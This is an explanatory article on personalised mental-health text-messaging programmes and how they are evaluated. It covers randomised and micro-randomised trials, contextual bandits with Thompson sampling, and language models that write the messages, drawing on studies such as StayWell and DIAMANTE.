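# Personalised text-message programmes for mental health: how they are tested for safety and benefit

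## What these programmes do and what has to be shown about them

Personalised text-message programmes for mental health are automated services that send people short texts about coping with low mood, anxiety or stress, usually every day for several weeks. Some send every subscriber the same texts, while others use a person's earlier answers to choose what to send next and when. University researchers, health services and charities run most of them. Recipients range from psychiatric patients to members of the public who saw a Facebook advertisement.

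StayWell, a 60-day programme from the University of California, Berkeley, is a fairly typical example of how these programmes run. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*. A participant gets a tip between 9 in the morning and 6 in the evening. It might suggest that she break up a task she has been putting off and reward herself after each piece. Three hours later a second text asks, "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?", where 9 is best. If she has not answered within two hours, the system sends a reminder half the time. If she answers, she may get a line of feedback suited to a low, middling or high rating. The researchers set the chance of feedback at 33, 66 or 100 per cent for different people, to see whether it affected how often they replied. On some days participants get the mood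 question without a tip.

The tips come from two talking therapies. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is based on the idea that thoughts, actions and feelings affect one another, so a person can change how she feels by changing what she does or how she interprets a situation. One part of CBT, behavioural activation, encourages enjoyable activities and discourages avoidance (Aguilera, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021, *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*). Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) teaches concrete skills in four modules: mindfulness, distress tolerance, emotion regulation and interpersonal effectiveness (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *MEM-STRESS*). Distress tolerance means getting through a bad hour without trying to fix its cause.

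StayWell's library holds 192 texts in six categories: accumulating positives (pleasant activities), building mastery (activities that give a sense of competence), distress tolerance, helpful thinking, interpersonal effectiveness, and "PLEASE" skills, which concern illness, food, drugs and alcohol, sleep and exercise. Evidence that CBT works over weeks with a therapist does not necessarily mean that a twenty-word tip sent by text will work. The StayWell researchers also did not check whether anyone followed the tips.

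Texting is attractive because it is cheap and reaches people whom apps miss. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people on lower incomes may not own a smartphone or use apps regularly. Aguilera and colleagues put smartphone ownership among lower-income American adults at 76 per cent. Users also don't have to install an app or remember to open it. *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* (Suffoletto, 2024) cites an industry survey of 1,019 adults in the United States and Canada in which 74 per cent said they read every text they get. Recruitment can also be cheap. StayWell spent $2,383 on Facebook advertisements, and 814 people in its final sample came through social media, at roughly three dollars each. According to *Augmenting Mental Health Support for Patients*, Text4Hope, a programme that started in Alberta, Canada, during the COVID-19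 pandemic, had more than 54,000 subscribers by July 2021, so a fault in a service of that size can reach tens of thousands of people.

### Four kinds of programme

Programmes differ most in how they choose the next message. In a fixed programme, people write every text in advance and the texts go out on a schedule. *Changes in Stress, Anxiety, and Depression Levels of Subscribers* describes Text4Hope, whose subscribers texted one word to a short number and then got a message at 9 each morning for three months. MoreGoodDays, a similar service for young people in Alberta, ran for a year on the same plan and sent everyone identical one-way texts, according to *Subscribers’ Perspectives and Satisfaction with the MoreGoodDays Supportive Text Messaging Program*.

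A fixed programme can still offer something like a conversation. Small Steps, a free eight-week service from the charity Mental Health America, sends short interactive dialogues. *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes it as automated and rules-based, meaning that its designers decided in advance how it responds. Most "just-in-time adaptive interventions" in mental health, which adjust support to a person's changing state and setting, also work this way. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) reports a search up to August 2023 that found only five, four of which used decision trees. One, for depression, asks five times a day whether something stressful has happened in the past three hours and whether it set off brooding. If so, and if the person is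 not driving or otherwise busy, it sends an exercise matched to the trigger. The programme adapts to the person's answers but does not learn from them, because its rules stay the same throughout.

Other programmes tailor once, at the start. Text4Support sorts patients by diagnosis or main concern, and each gets daily texts from the matching bank.

StayWell's adaptive version belongs to a third kind, in which a learning algorithm selects the messages. Every morning the software updates a statistical model for each participant from her mood ratings, the categories and times of earlier tips, and the day of the week. It then picks the category (or no tip) and the time window that the model predicts will be followed by the best mood. The texts come from the same library of 192.

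In the last kind a language model writes the text. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, separated the choosing from the writing in a 30-day study of messages about exercise. They compared five methods:

- random choice among four types of message;
- choice by a learning algorithm;
- a language model that both chose the type and wrote the text;
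- the same model with ten days of the person's history;
- a combination in which the algorithm chose and the language model wrote.

Participants rated the language model's messages as more acceptable than the impersonal ones, and the combination did about as well as the language model alone. However, only 54 of the 93 people who enrolled took an active part, and the study provided little evidence about lasting motivation.

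The main argument for the combination is that it is easier to inspect. One language model can choose a technique and phrase it in a single step, but *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) warns that such systems are opaque, which makes them difficult to use in regulated health care. Shimgekar and colleagues compromised with a stress chatbot that converses freely but may recommend only skills from a closed list of 48.

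For safety, the dividing line is whether a person has read the text before it is sent, so using a language model somewhere in the process does not by itself put a programme in this group. In *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence* (2026), AI drafted about half of 83 medication reminders, and 181 adults taking antidepressants then rated samples of them before any large trial. By the time such a reminder reaches a patient, it is part of a fixed library.

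### How a trial shows that a programme helps

Trials in this field commonly measure depression with the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, and anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and 10 is a common cut-off for symptoms that deserve clinical attention, though neither score is a diagnosis. StayWell's participants started with average scores of 11.1 on the PHQ-8 and 10.1 on the GAD-7, just above the cut-off on both.

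Symptom scores often fall even without treatment. People tend to sign up when they feel bad, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. In the first StayWell study, from April to December 2020, PHQ-8 scores fell by 1.72 points on average, but the study had no untreated comparison group, and only 193 of the 303 people who entered completed the final questionnaire. The texts, the passage of time or changes in the pandemic may have caused the fall.

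A comparison group solves this only if it is otherwise similar to the group receiving the messages. One Text4Hope study compared people who had received six weeks of messages with people who had just subscribed, and the six-week group scored 20.9 per cent lower on the combined scales. But people who stay for six weeks and then answer a survey may differ from new subscribers in many ways. *Augmenting Mental Health Support for Patients* calls this study a randomised trial, but *Mental Health Outreach via Supportive Text Messages during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which appears to be the original report of the same comparison, says it was not one.

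Randomisation means that chance alone decides what each person receives. With enough people, the groups match on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the effect. Liu and colleagues used randomisation to test wordings of a writing exercise on 3,817 Small Steps users. The share who replied to one wording minus the share who replied to another estimates the average effect of the change in wording.

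The meaning of the difference between groups depends on what the control group got. A waitlist control group gets nothing until later, so the difference includes every effect of taking part, even the comfort of regular contact. An active control group gets some other contact or content, which makes the test harder. StayWell's control group got the mood question, the reminders and the feedback but no tips. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suspect that a daily prompt to notice one's mood is itself a treatment, and they recommend a future comparison with a waitlist or with nothing. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with both ChatGPT and no intervention. Over three weeks, depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group that got no intervention. Without the ChatGPT group, readers might well have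 credited the therapeutic design for the improvement.

Randomised groups stay comparable only if nobody is dropped from them, so intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the programme. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, used this method, but StayWell did not. Of the 1,272 people who enrolled in StayWell, the researchers excluded 54 who had texted "stop" and 97 whose messages a coding error had affected. Only 949 of the remaining 1,121 supplied final symptom scores, so about a quarter of those who enrolled are missing from the comparison of symptoms. If people quit because the texts annoyed or upset them, leaving them out makes the result look better than it should.

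Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert their results to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Suffoletto reports a pooled difference of 0.23 in favour of texting, from seven depression trials with 845 patients. StayWell's PHQ-8 scores had a standard deviation of 5.93 at the start, so 0.23 would be about 1.4 points on that scale.

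The 95 per cent confidence interval around that estimate ran from −0.02 to 0.48. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, so this one is roughly the range of effects that fits the data, from no benefit to nearly three PHQ-8 points. Because the interval includes zero, seven trials of that size were not enough to establish whether texting helps.

### Four claims, and why learning makes them harder

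Anyone who offers such a programme to the public has to support four claims: it sends the messages it should, people use it, it helps them, and it does not cause unacceptable harm. An assurance case is the structured argument that links evidence to each claim. All four are easier to support for a fixed programme than for one whose algorithm keeps learning.

Researchers can check a fixed programme by comparing the log of sent messages with the schedule. A learning algorithm has no schedule, so an odd run of messages could be a fault, exploration (sending an option that does not look best at present in order to learn about it), or the right choice for that person. Faults are also hard to notice because the participant still gets a sensible tip. In the 2020 study, a coding error gave everyone random messages, so the researchers could not make the planned comparison with the learning algorithm.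 The plan for that study, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021), had the researchers check the randomisation about once every two months, which is as long as one participant's entire programme. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, go much further and recommend saving a copy of every update to the algorithm, the data behind it, and the probability of each choice it made.

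People who ignore a programme's texts lose the benefit of them. If the software learns from replies, as StayWell's did, ignoring its mood question also gives the algorithm less data. StayWell's algorithm learned only from each participant's own ratings. Seven options for the tip and three time windows make 21 combinations, so even a rating every day for 60 days would give an average of fewer than three per combination. The model shares information across combinations, which helps when ratings are few, but if people skip the question on their worst days, it still learns mostly from their better ones.

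A trial that measures the benefit of a fixed programme tests what later users will get, but a learning programme's output differs from person to person and changes as data come in. Trella and colleagues point out that researchers can validate such an algorithm only once the trial is over. Another question is whether the algorithm's choice of messages adds any benefit. StayWell included a group that got tips at random to test this, and found no significant difference in symptoms across its groups as a whole. Its algorithm was designed to improve mood three hours after a tip, and repeated short-term improvements do not necessarily lower a person's PHQ-8 score.

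A closed message library gives real protection against harm. StayWell's team drafted 250 texts, read them and dropped the unclear ones before anyone received them, and an algorithm that only selects from the library cannot add to it. Text that a language model writes on the spot has no such safeguard unless a person reviews each message. But reading the library does not show in what pattern an algorithm will send the messages. Trella and colleagues worry that too many messages can burden people until they drop out, and that too few can leave them without the benefit. In their trial, which prompted 70 people to brush their teeth, staff checked every day whether anyone's message count was above an upper limit or below a lower one.

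Learning could also reduce harm. A fixed programme keeps sending someone an unhelpful kind of tip until she texts "stop". An algorithm that receives her mood ratings can switch to another kind when they fall, but only if she is still answering, and only after she has received some of the unhelpful tips.

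## How the software chooses the next message

A learning programme repeats the same short cycle for every message, and in StayWell the cycle begins each morning. Suppose a participant is three weeks into the programme. The software has a record of her mood ratings so far, the category and time of each earlier tip, her average mood over the past week, and the number of days since she last received each category. It uses these to predict the rating she would give for every option, such as a building-mastery tip before noon, the same kind of tip in the early afternoon, a distress-tolerance tip, or no tip at all. It picks one and sends a text from that category. Three hours later she replies with a mood rating of 6. The next morning the software adds the 6 to her record, refits its model and chooses again.

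She might have replied with an 8 after a different tip, but the software receives only her reply to the tip it sent. The messages it selects therefore determine what data it has to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster can see whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

### The contextual bandit

Computer scientists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines with unknown payouts has to try them to find out which one pays best, and loses coins on the poor ones. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each pull, and the best machine may depend on that information.

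The formal definition has four parts. At each decision time *t* there is:

- a context *X*, which is everything the software knows before it chooses (yesterday's mood, the day of the week);
- an action *A*, which is one option from a fixed set (the six tip categories or no tip);
- a reward *R*, the number that comes back afterwards (the mood rating);
- a policy, the rule that turns the current context and all the earlier contexts, actions and rewards into a probability for each action.

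The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of the rewards. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2023) set up the problem this way in *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, for an eight-week texting programme they ran with Mental Health America for 1,100 users. The reward was the user's rating, from 1 to 5, of how helpful the messages had been.

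The obvious policy, always sending the category of message with the highest predicted reward, can permanently exclude a good category. If that category happens to get two poor ratings early on, its prediction drops below the others and the software stops sending it. The software then receives no new ratings that could correct the prediction.

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses messages by keeping track of uncertainty. For each option, the software stores a probability distribution for the average reward, which is wide when the option has few ratings and narrow when it has many. At each decision, it draws one random value from each distribution and sends the option with the highest draw. The probability of sending an option therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Exploration decreases as the distributions narrow,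 so nobody has to set a separate rate for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme has two categories of tips, A and B, and the reward is the person's mood rating from 1 to 9. Before collecting any data, the designer assumes that the person's average mood after a tip from each category is probably around 6, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. This assumption is called the prior. Individual ratings vary around the category's true average with an SD of 1.5, because mood depends on much besides the tip.

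Category A then gets four ratings that average 6.8, and B gets two that average 6.2. With normal distributions, the updated estimate (the posterior) is a weighted average of the prior and the data, where each part counts in proportion to one divided by its variance. For *n* ratings:

posterior mean = (6/1² + *n* × average/1.5²) ÷ (1/1² + *n*/1.5²)

posterior SD = 1 ÷ √(1/1² + *n*/1.5²)

| Category | Ratings | Average rating | Posterior mean | Posterior SD | Chance of going out next |
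|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.8 | 6.51 | 0.60 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 6.2 | 6.09 | 0.73 | 33% |

Both estimates are closer to 6 than the raw averages are, and B's moves a larger share of the way towards 6 because it is based on less data. The last column is calculated from the difference between the two random draws, which has a mean of 0.42 in A's favour and an SD of 0.94 (the square root of 0.60² + 0.73²). B's draw is therefore higher about 33 per cent of the time.

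Option B appears worse but still has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, because the evidence against it is very weak. The raw averages differ by 0.6, and that difference has a standard error of 1.3.

If B is sent and the person replies with an 8, B's posterior mean rises to 6.46 and its chance of being chosen next time rises to about 48 per cent. If she replies with a 4 instead, its chance falls to about 18 per cent. One rating can change the odds considerably at this stage. After 30 ratings for each category, with the same averages of 6.8 and 6.2, B's chance would be down to about 7 per cent. Collecting those ratings would take 60 days of unbroken replies, even with only two categories.

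Real systems replace the single average for each category with a regression, so that the prediction can depend on the context. The software draws a set of regression coefficients at random and sends the option that scores best under them. Kumar and colleagues simulated a case where context matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, explaining the rationale for an exercise earned a reward of 0.875 from people in a good mood, compared with 0.5 for leaving it out. For people in a low mood, explaining the rationale did worse than leaving it out. The algorithm learned this from the ratings, and the average reward from people in a good mood was 0.14 higher than under random assignment.

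The algorithm in their live programme also corrected an early mistake. In roughly the first month, messages without a web link did slightly better, so the algorithm sent more of them in the second. Messages with links later got better ratings, and the algorithm steadily shifted towards them in months three and four.

This flexibility makes it harder for researchers to tell afterwards whether the options really differed, because an algorithm that sends few messages of the weaker kind collects little data about them. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations with a sample of 100, a statistical test detected a real difference 87 per cent of the time under random assignment and 72 per cent of the time under Thompson sampling. With a sample of 1,000, the two rates were nearly equal. Kumar and colleagues hedged in the live programme by having the software choose between the two methods with equal probability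 at each decision.

### StayWell and DIAMANTE

The 24-week DIAMANTE trial tested messages about walking among US adults with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports results for 168 people. DIAMANTE and StayWell shared some researchers and a texting platform, but their algorithms differ in nearly every important way.

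| | StayWell | DIAMANTE |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Mood rating three hours after the tip | Steps over the coming day, counted by the phone |
| Daily options | Six tip categories or no tip | Four kinds of feedback on steps or none, plus three kinds of motivational message or none |
| Time windows | Three, from 9 am to 6 pm | Four, from 8 am to 8 pm |
| Model | A separate linear regression for each person | A contextual bandit whose inputs include age, gender and depression score at the start |
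| Exploration | No published rule | Thompson sampling |
| Length | 60 days | 168 days |

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues write that they used the regressions to choose the message category and time that would optimise mood, but they do not explain how the algorithm would try options that looked worse. If it always took the top prediction, it could have dropped a good option after two unlucky ratings.

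The record of sent messages suggests a different problem, which is that the algorithm's overall mix of categories was much like a random draw. People in the adaptive group received between 7.98 and 8.44 messages from each category on average, counting "no tip" as a category, and people in the random group received between 8.10 and 8.48. The averages could be similar even if the algorithm had found each person's favourite, since one person's favourite may be another's least useful. But in that case some people should have received 25 or 30 tips of one kind, and nobody received more than 18, which was also the highest count in the random group. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues describe the adaptive group's messages as more varied, but there is little sign of that in these numbers. The algorithm may still have been good at choosing which day or hour to send a category.

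DIAMANTE's algorithm chose messages in clearly different proportions from random selection. It withheld the motivational message on 9.3 per cent of occasions, compared with 24.3 per cent in the random group. It sent messages about the benefits of walking 37.2 per cent of the time (24.8 per cent at random) and messages meant to build confidence 19.3 per cent of the time (25.6 per cent at random). The algorithm learned to send more messages as well as a different mix, which makes it harder to say why step counts rose most in the adaptive group.

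Part of the explanation for StayWell may be that there was little to learn. Figueroa and colleagues analysed the random group in 2026 and found that no category of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average compared with sending no tip. If A and B differed by 0.06 in the worked example, Thompson sampling would still send B about 44 per cent of the time after 30 ratings of each, so it would look random even when working properly. The example's other numbers are close to the real ones. Mood in the random group averaged 6.17 with an SD of 1.92, which includes differences between people as well as each person's ups and downs.

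### Learning from one person or from everyone

StayWell's algorithm learned from each participant separately, so it was always short of data. People in the adaptive group answered 74 per cent of the mood questions on average, giving about 43 ratings each. A regression with a coefficient for each category, time window and weekday has to estimate 15 numbers from those ratings, before it accounts for recent mood or the gaps between tips.

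The software would need still more data to learn that a category of message works only at certain hours. Figueroa and colleagues' plan for the 2020 version of StayWell used two separate regressions, one for the type of message and one for the timing. Separate models need less data, but they cannot represent a tip that helps in the morning and has no effect in the afternoon.

The opposite choice is to use one model for everybody. It learns fast, because 300 people produce as many ratings in a day as one person does in about ten months, but it will serve people who react differently from the majority badly. DIAMANTE seems to have pooled its data at least partly. A person's age and gender hardly change over 24 weeks, so they can improve a prediction only if the model compares several people.

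*IntelligentPooling* (2020) describes the dilemma in statistical terms: personalising adds variance (the estimates jump around because they rest on few data) and pooling adds bias (the estimates are steady but wrong for some people). It proposes an algorithm in between. The worked example uses the same basic idea, giving the person's own ratings a weight of *n*/(*n* + 2.25), which is 0.64 for A's four ratings and 0.47 for B's two, and giving the prior the rest. The designer assumed the prior's mean of 6 and SD of 1, whereas a partly pooled system estimates them from other participants. The more people's reactions vary, the larger the prior's SD and the sooner each person's own ratings outweigh the group's experience. In simulations the method did 26 per cent better than a leading alternative. The paper also reports a live trial with a small number of users, but describes the result only as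 promising.

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues think that a group model, more training data or a longer programme might have helped StayWell. They also cite advice to simulate such choices before launch. Kumar and colleagues did this, using a pilot with 50 people to set up their simulations.

Every design begins with no data, a problem known as a cold start. DIAMANTE began with a random message for each patient. A pooled model goes through its worst period once, with the first people to enrol, but individual models go through it again with each new participant, which can take up a good part of a 60-day programme. A sensible prior from an earlier study shortens this period. Song and colleagues mention a more adventurous proposal, to have a language model generate the early data. Participants would then receive fewer poor messages, provided that the simulated people react as real ones do.

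### Rewards that are missing or late

Kumar and colleagues' system made 8,521 assignments and received 813 ratings, fewer than one in ten, from 230 of its 1,100 users. The simplest way to handle missing ratings is to update the model only when a rating arrives, which works if the message doesn't affect whether people reply. Kumar and colleagues checked this for links and found that people responded to 22 per cent of messages with a link and 20 per cent of those without. If people had ignored the links they disliked and rated the ones they enjoyed, the average rating for links would have been too high and the algorithm would have sent too many. Counting silence as a score of zero can make the average too low, because a person may not reply when a tip has prompted her to go for a walk.

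Another problem with pooling is that the ratings came from about a fifth of the users, so a pooled model would choose messages for the other four-fifths based on the preferences of people who like to reply.

DIAMANTE avoided much of this because the phone counted steps without any effort from the patient. Participants still lost an average of 20 days of data out of 168, mostly because the app was not running. The system texted people whose data had stopped, and staff phoned them after three days if that did not work. The step counts could also be wrong, because the researchers gave no instructions about carrying the phone. If someone left it on a table all day, the algorithm would register hardly any walking and treat that as evidence against the message sent that morning.

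Delayed effects are a more basic difficulty, because a contextual bandit assumes that each day's message affects only that day's reward. Yet coping skills are taught so that people can use them later. If a breathing exercise sent on Monday first helps on Wednesday, the software attributes the benefit to Wednesday's message. Harm can also be delayed. The fifth cheerful text in a week may have no effect on that day's mood but lead someone to stop replying.

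Designers can deal with some of this through the context. StayWell's model included the time since each category was last sent, so it could in principle learn that a category becomes less effective when sent too often. But it still chose each tip only for its effect on the next rating. Designers can also subtract a small penalty from the reward for each message, to approximate the burden it adds.

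It is hard to tell from the data how long a message's effect lasts. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes a trial in which an algorithm chose texts about taking medication for 29 patients, whose adherence was measured by pill bottles. Adherence averaged 90.7 per cent on days when the text gave patients feedback on their own record, and 90.2 per cent on the day after. The effect of the feedback may have lasted, or the algorithm may have sent feedback mainly to patients who were taking their pills anyway, in which case the figures are little evidence of the message's effect.

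Full reinforcement learning accounts for delayed effects. It estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the later rewards likely to follow from the person's resulting state. This requires learning how people change from day to day as well as how they respond, which takes far more data. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains why the data are hard to get: designers cannot experiment at length on the people concerned, they rarely have a realistic simulator, and conditions change enough between deployments that the policy needs re-optimising. In programmes of two to six months, it is often reasonable to use a bandit, which considers only immediate rewards, because there may be too little data for full reinforcement learning to work.

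### When a language model writes the message

All of these algorithms choose from texts that people wrote beforehand. When a language model writes the text, it can also pick the technique, or a bandit can pick the technique and instruct the model to use it. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) describes a third arrangement, in which a Thompson sampling bandit proposes options and the language model filters them using the user's stated preferences.

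Song and colleagues' field study of exercise messages tested the first two arrangements against simpler ones, with 54 active participants over four weeks. Each day the participants rated their confidence about exercising, among other things, and wrote a few lines about their day. The system then picked one of the five approaches at random, so everyone could receive all of them. The messages used four techniques: asking people to track their activity, stressing the gains from exercise, stressing the losses from inactivity, and comparing people with others. Participants rated each message from 1 to 5, and the bandit used those ratings as its reward.

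| Approach | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random technique, fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit's technique, fixed text | 2.76 |
| Language model chooses and writes | 3.79 |
| The same, with the person's recent history | 3.89 |
| Bandit chooses, language model writes | 3.79 |

Using a language model to write the messages raised scores by about one point, but adding a bandit algorithm to choose the technique had no detectable further effect. After adjustment for mood, technique and other factors, the combination scored 0.20 points higher than the language model alone, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.45, so the bandit may still have a modest benefit.

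There are good reasons not to read this as a general verdict on bandits. Each of the two bandits had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from. The algorithm as Song and colleagues write it also had a limitation that is easy to miss. It predicts the rating by adding a term for the person's context to a term for the technique:

predicted rating = (context × its coefficients) + (effect of the technique)

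The context term is the same for all four techniques, so it cannot change which of them ranks highest. Whatever a participant reported about her confidence that day, her odds of being sent each technique were the same as anyone else's. To personalise the choice, the model would have needed terms for combinations of context and technique, like the pairing of mood and rationale in Kumar and colleagues' simulation. The omission may have made little difference here, because Song and colleagues later looked for effects of such combinations and found only weak signs of them.

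The full-point advantage for generated text also needs careful interpretation, because the fixed texts were short and the generated ones much longer, which by itself may have made them seem more personal. Only the language model received what participants had written about their day. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, which covers the same study and includes interviews with nine participants, suggests that this difference mattered most. People who had written a paragraph felt ignored when the reply asked them to enter their minutes of walking. One said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Choosing better among the four fixed texts could not have solved this problem. The interviews also show that ratings of perceived helpfulness are easily swayed, since participants re-ranked the same messages when they learned how each had been produced.

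When the language model chose the type of message itself, 60 to 70 per cent of its messages stressed the gains from exercise, while the bandits spread their choices more evenly. Participants rated that technique highest, at 3.74 compared with 3.22 for tracking activity. However, the language model wrote so many of the gain messages that much of this 0.52-point gap reflects better writing, and after adjustment it shrinks to 0.23. One drawback of the bandits' variety was that they kept sending messages about the losses from inactivity, which participants liked least (2.93). Several interviewees still enjoyed the variety, and one thought that people who chose for themselves would stick to a single type and never discover the others.

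A habit like this matters more in mental health, where users would miss most of a therapy's skills if the model nearly always suggested positive thinking. A bandit reduces that risk and is easier to inspect. It is also cheaper to run, because the prompt no longer has to describe every technique. A designer who wanted only variety could probably get it by telling the language model to rotate among techniques. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, and newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

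Combining the two creates a problem for the bandit, however. A rating of a fixed text applies to that exact wording. But a language model turns "stress the gains" into a different text each day, perhaps warm and specific one day and bland the next, and an ordinary bandit attributes both ratings to the technique alone. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) splits the problem into two models. One predicts measurable features of the text's wording from the instruction and context. The other predicts the reward from those features. Thompson sampling then draws from both, so the choice allows for uncertainty about the writing as well as the reader. Designers can train the first model before launch on large numbers of generated texts that nobody receives, and save the scarce human ratings for the second. Song and colleagues report that the method chose better than its rivals in simulated exercise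 programmes.

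## Measuring what one message does to mood

A learning algorithm can do better than random selection only if some messages improve a person's mood more than others. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of one short text from everything else that happens to the person that day.

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to a group once, at the start, and compares the groups at the end. This measures the effect of the whole programme but does not show which texts contributed. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point. In StayWell's random group, the software drew one of seven options each day (six categories of tip or no tip, with equal chances) and one of three time windows. Someone who stayed for 60 days was therefore randomised 60 times, and the analysis compares the days when people got a given kind of tip with the days when they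 got none.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with HeartSteps, a six-week trial of phone prompts to move more. It had 37 participants, each with 210 decision points. A prompt raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −1 to 31 per cent. The estimated effect fell from 66 per cent on the first day to 16 per cent by the middle of the trial. An ordinary trial of 37 people could not have shown this fall, which suggests that people got used to the prompts.

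Such a trial estimates a causal excursion effect, which is the difference a message makes at one decision point for people who have been getting messages on the trial's usual schedule until then. The schedule matters because a text may do less for someone who gets four a day than for someone who gets one every other day. In StayWell, a day without a tip usually came after several days with tips. If Monday's tip still helps on Tuesday, mood will be better on Tuesday even without a new tip, so the measured effect will be smaller. A small effect from one message therefore does not show that the whole programme is useless.

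### The estimator

The simplest analysis would take the average mood after a distress-tolerance tip and subtract the average mood on days with no tip. The standard method, weighted and centred least squares, refines that subtraction. Lin and Qian (2025), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, extended it to trials with several kinds of message. For StayWell, it means finding the values of α and β that minimise this sum over all people and days:

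sum of W × [Y − g·α − (C₁β₁ + C₂β₂ + … + C₆β₆)]²

- Y is the mood rating three hours after the tip.
- g·α predicts that rating from information available before the tip, such as recent mood or the day of the programme.
- C₁ to C₆ record which category the software sent. Each is 1 for the category sent and 0 for the others, minus the probability of sending that category (this subtraction is the "centring"). With a probability of 1/7, C is 6/7 on days with that category and −1/7 on all other days.
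- β₁ to β₆ are the results, the average effect of each category compared with no tip.
- W is a weight, which equals 1 if the probabilities never change.

The software chose the tip at random, independently of anything that came before it, so a poor prediction g·α makes the estimate of β noisier but does not bias it. Qian and colleagues also recommend robust standard errors, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

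The weights matter when the probabilities vary. Suppose a tip has no effect on mood, and the software sends it on 50 of a person's 100 bad days and 10 of her 100 good days. Her later mood averages 5 on bad days and 7 on good days. The average after the tip is then 5.3, compared with 6.3 without it, so the tip appears to lower her mood by about one point. The method corrects this by dividing the tip's overall probability (0.3) by its probability on that day. Tips on bad days get a weight of 0.6 and tips on good days a weight of 3. After the same correction to the days without a tip, both averages are 6.

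### Why adaptive data are harder to analyse

This correction requires a record of each option's probability of being sent, and none of those probabilities can be zero. If an algorithm always sends the option it predicts will work best, the others are never sent, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data. StayWell's adaptive group may have this problem, since its researchers published no rule for exploring other options.

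When a programme pools data across people, one person's ratings affect which messages others get. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) proved in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* that the usual formulas can then understate the uncertainty, and they provide a corrected formula.

A larger sample does not always help either. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, describe simple cases in which repeated runs of the same trial would sometimes find a positive effect and sometimes a negative one, however many people took part. Early chance differences can decide which option the algorithm favours, and that choice affects everyone's later data. Standard Thompson sampling can have this fault. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that some common algorithms may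 never settle on a stable policy if their model of the reward is wrong, which makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. Algorithms that change the probability of choosing each option smoothly are safer than those that jump to whichever option is ahead.

StayWell's random group avoids all these problems, because its probabilities stayed at one in seven throughout.

### Average effects in StayWell

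Figueroa and colleagues applied the method to the 373 adults in that group, who joined StayWell between December 2021 and September 2022. The table gives their estimates in points on the 1 to 9 mood scale, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Category | Effect compared with no tip | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating positives | 0.019 | 0.056 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
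| Building mastery | 0.031 | 0.059 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Distress tolerance | 0.007 | 0.055 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Helpful thinking | 0.052 | 0.054 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.053 | 0.054 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
| PLEASE skills | 0.009 | 0.053 | −0.09 to 0.11 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are narrow enough to make an average benefit of more than about 0.16 points unlikely for any category. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the mood ratings (1.92). All six estimates are positive, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because they all use the same days without a tip for comparison. If mood happened to be slightly low on those days, all six estimates would be too high.

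Two earlier phases of StayWell had similar results. Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, analysed data from 303 adults in the 2020 phase and 266 in the 2021 phase. In 2020, mood was 0.03 points higher after behavioural activation tips than after other coping tips, with a standard error of 0.04. The 2021 phase added social-support tips and a no-tip option. Mood was 0.06 to 0.10 points higher after the three kinds of tip than after no tip, but again none of the differences was statistically significant.

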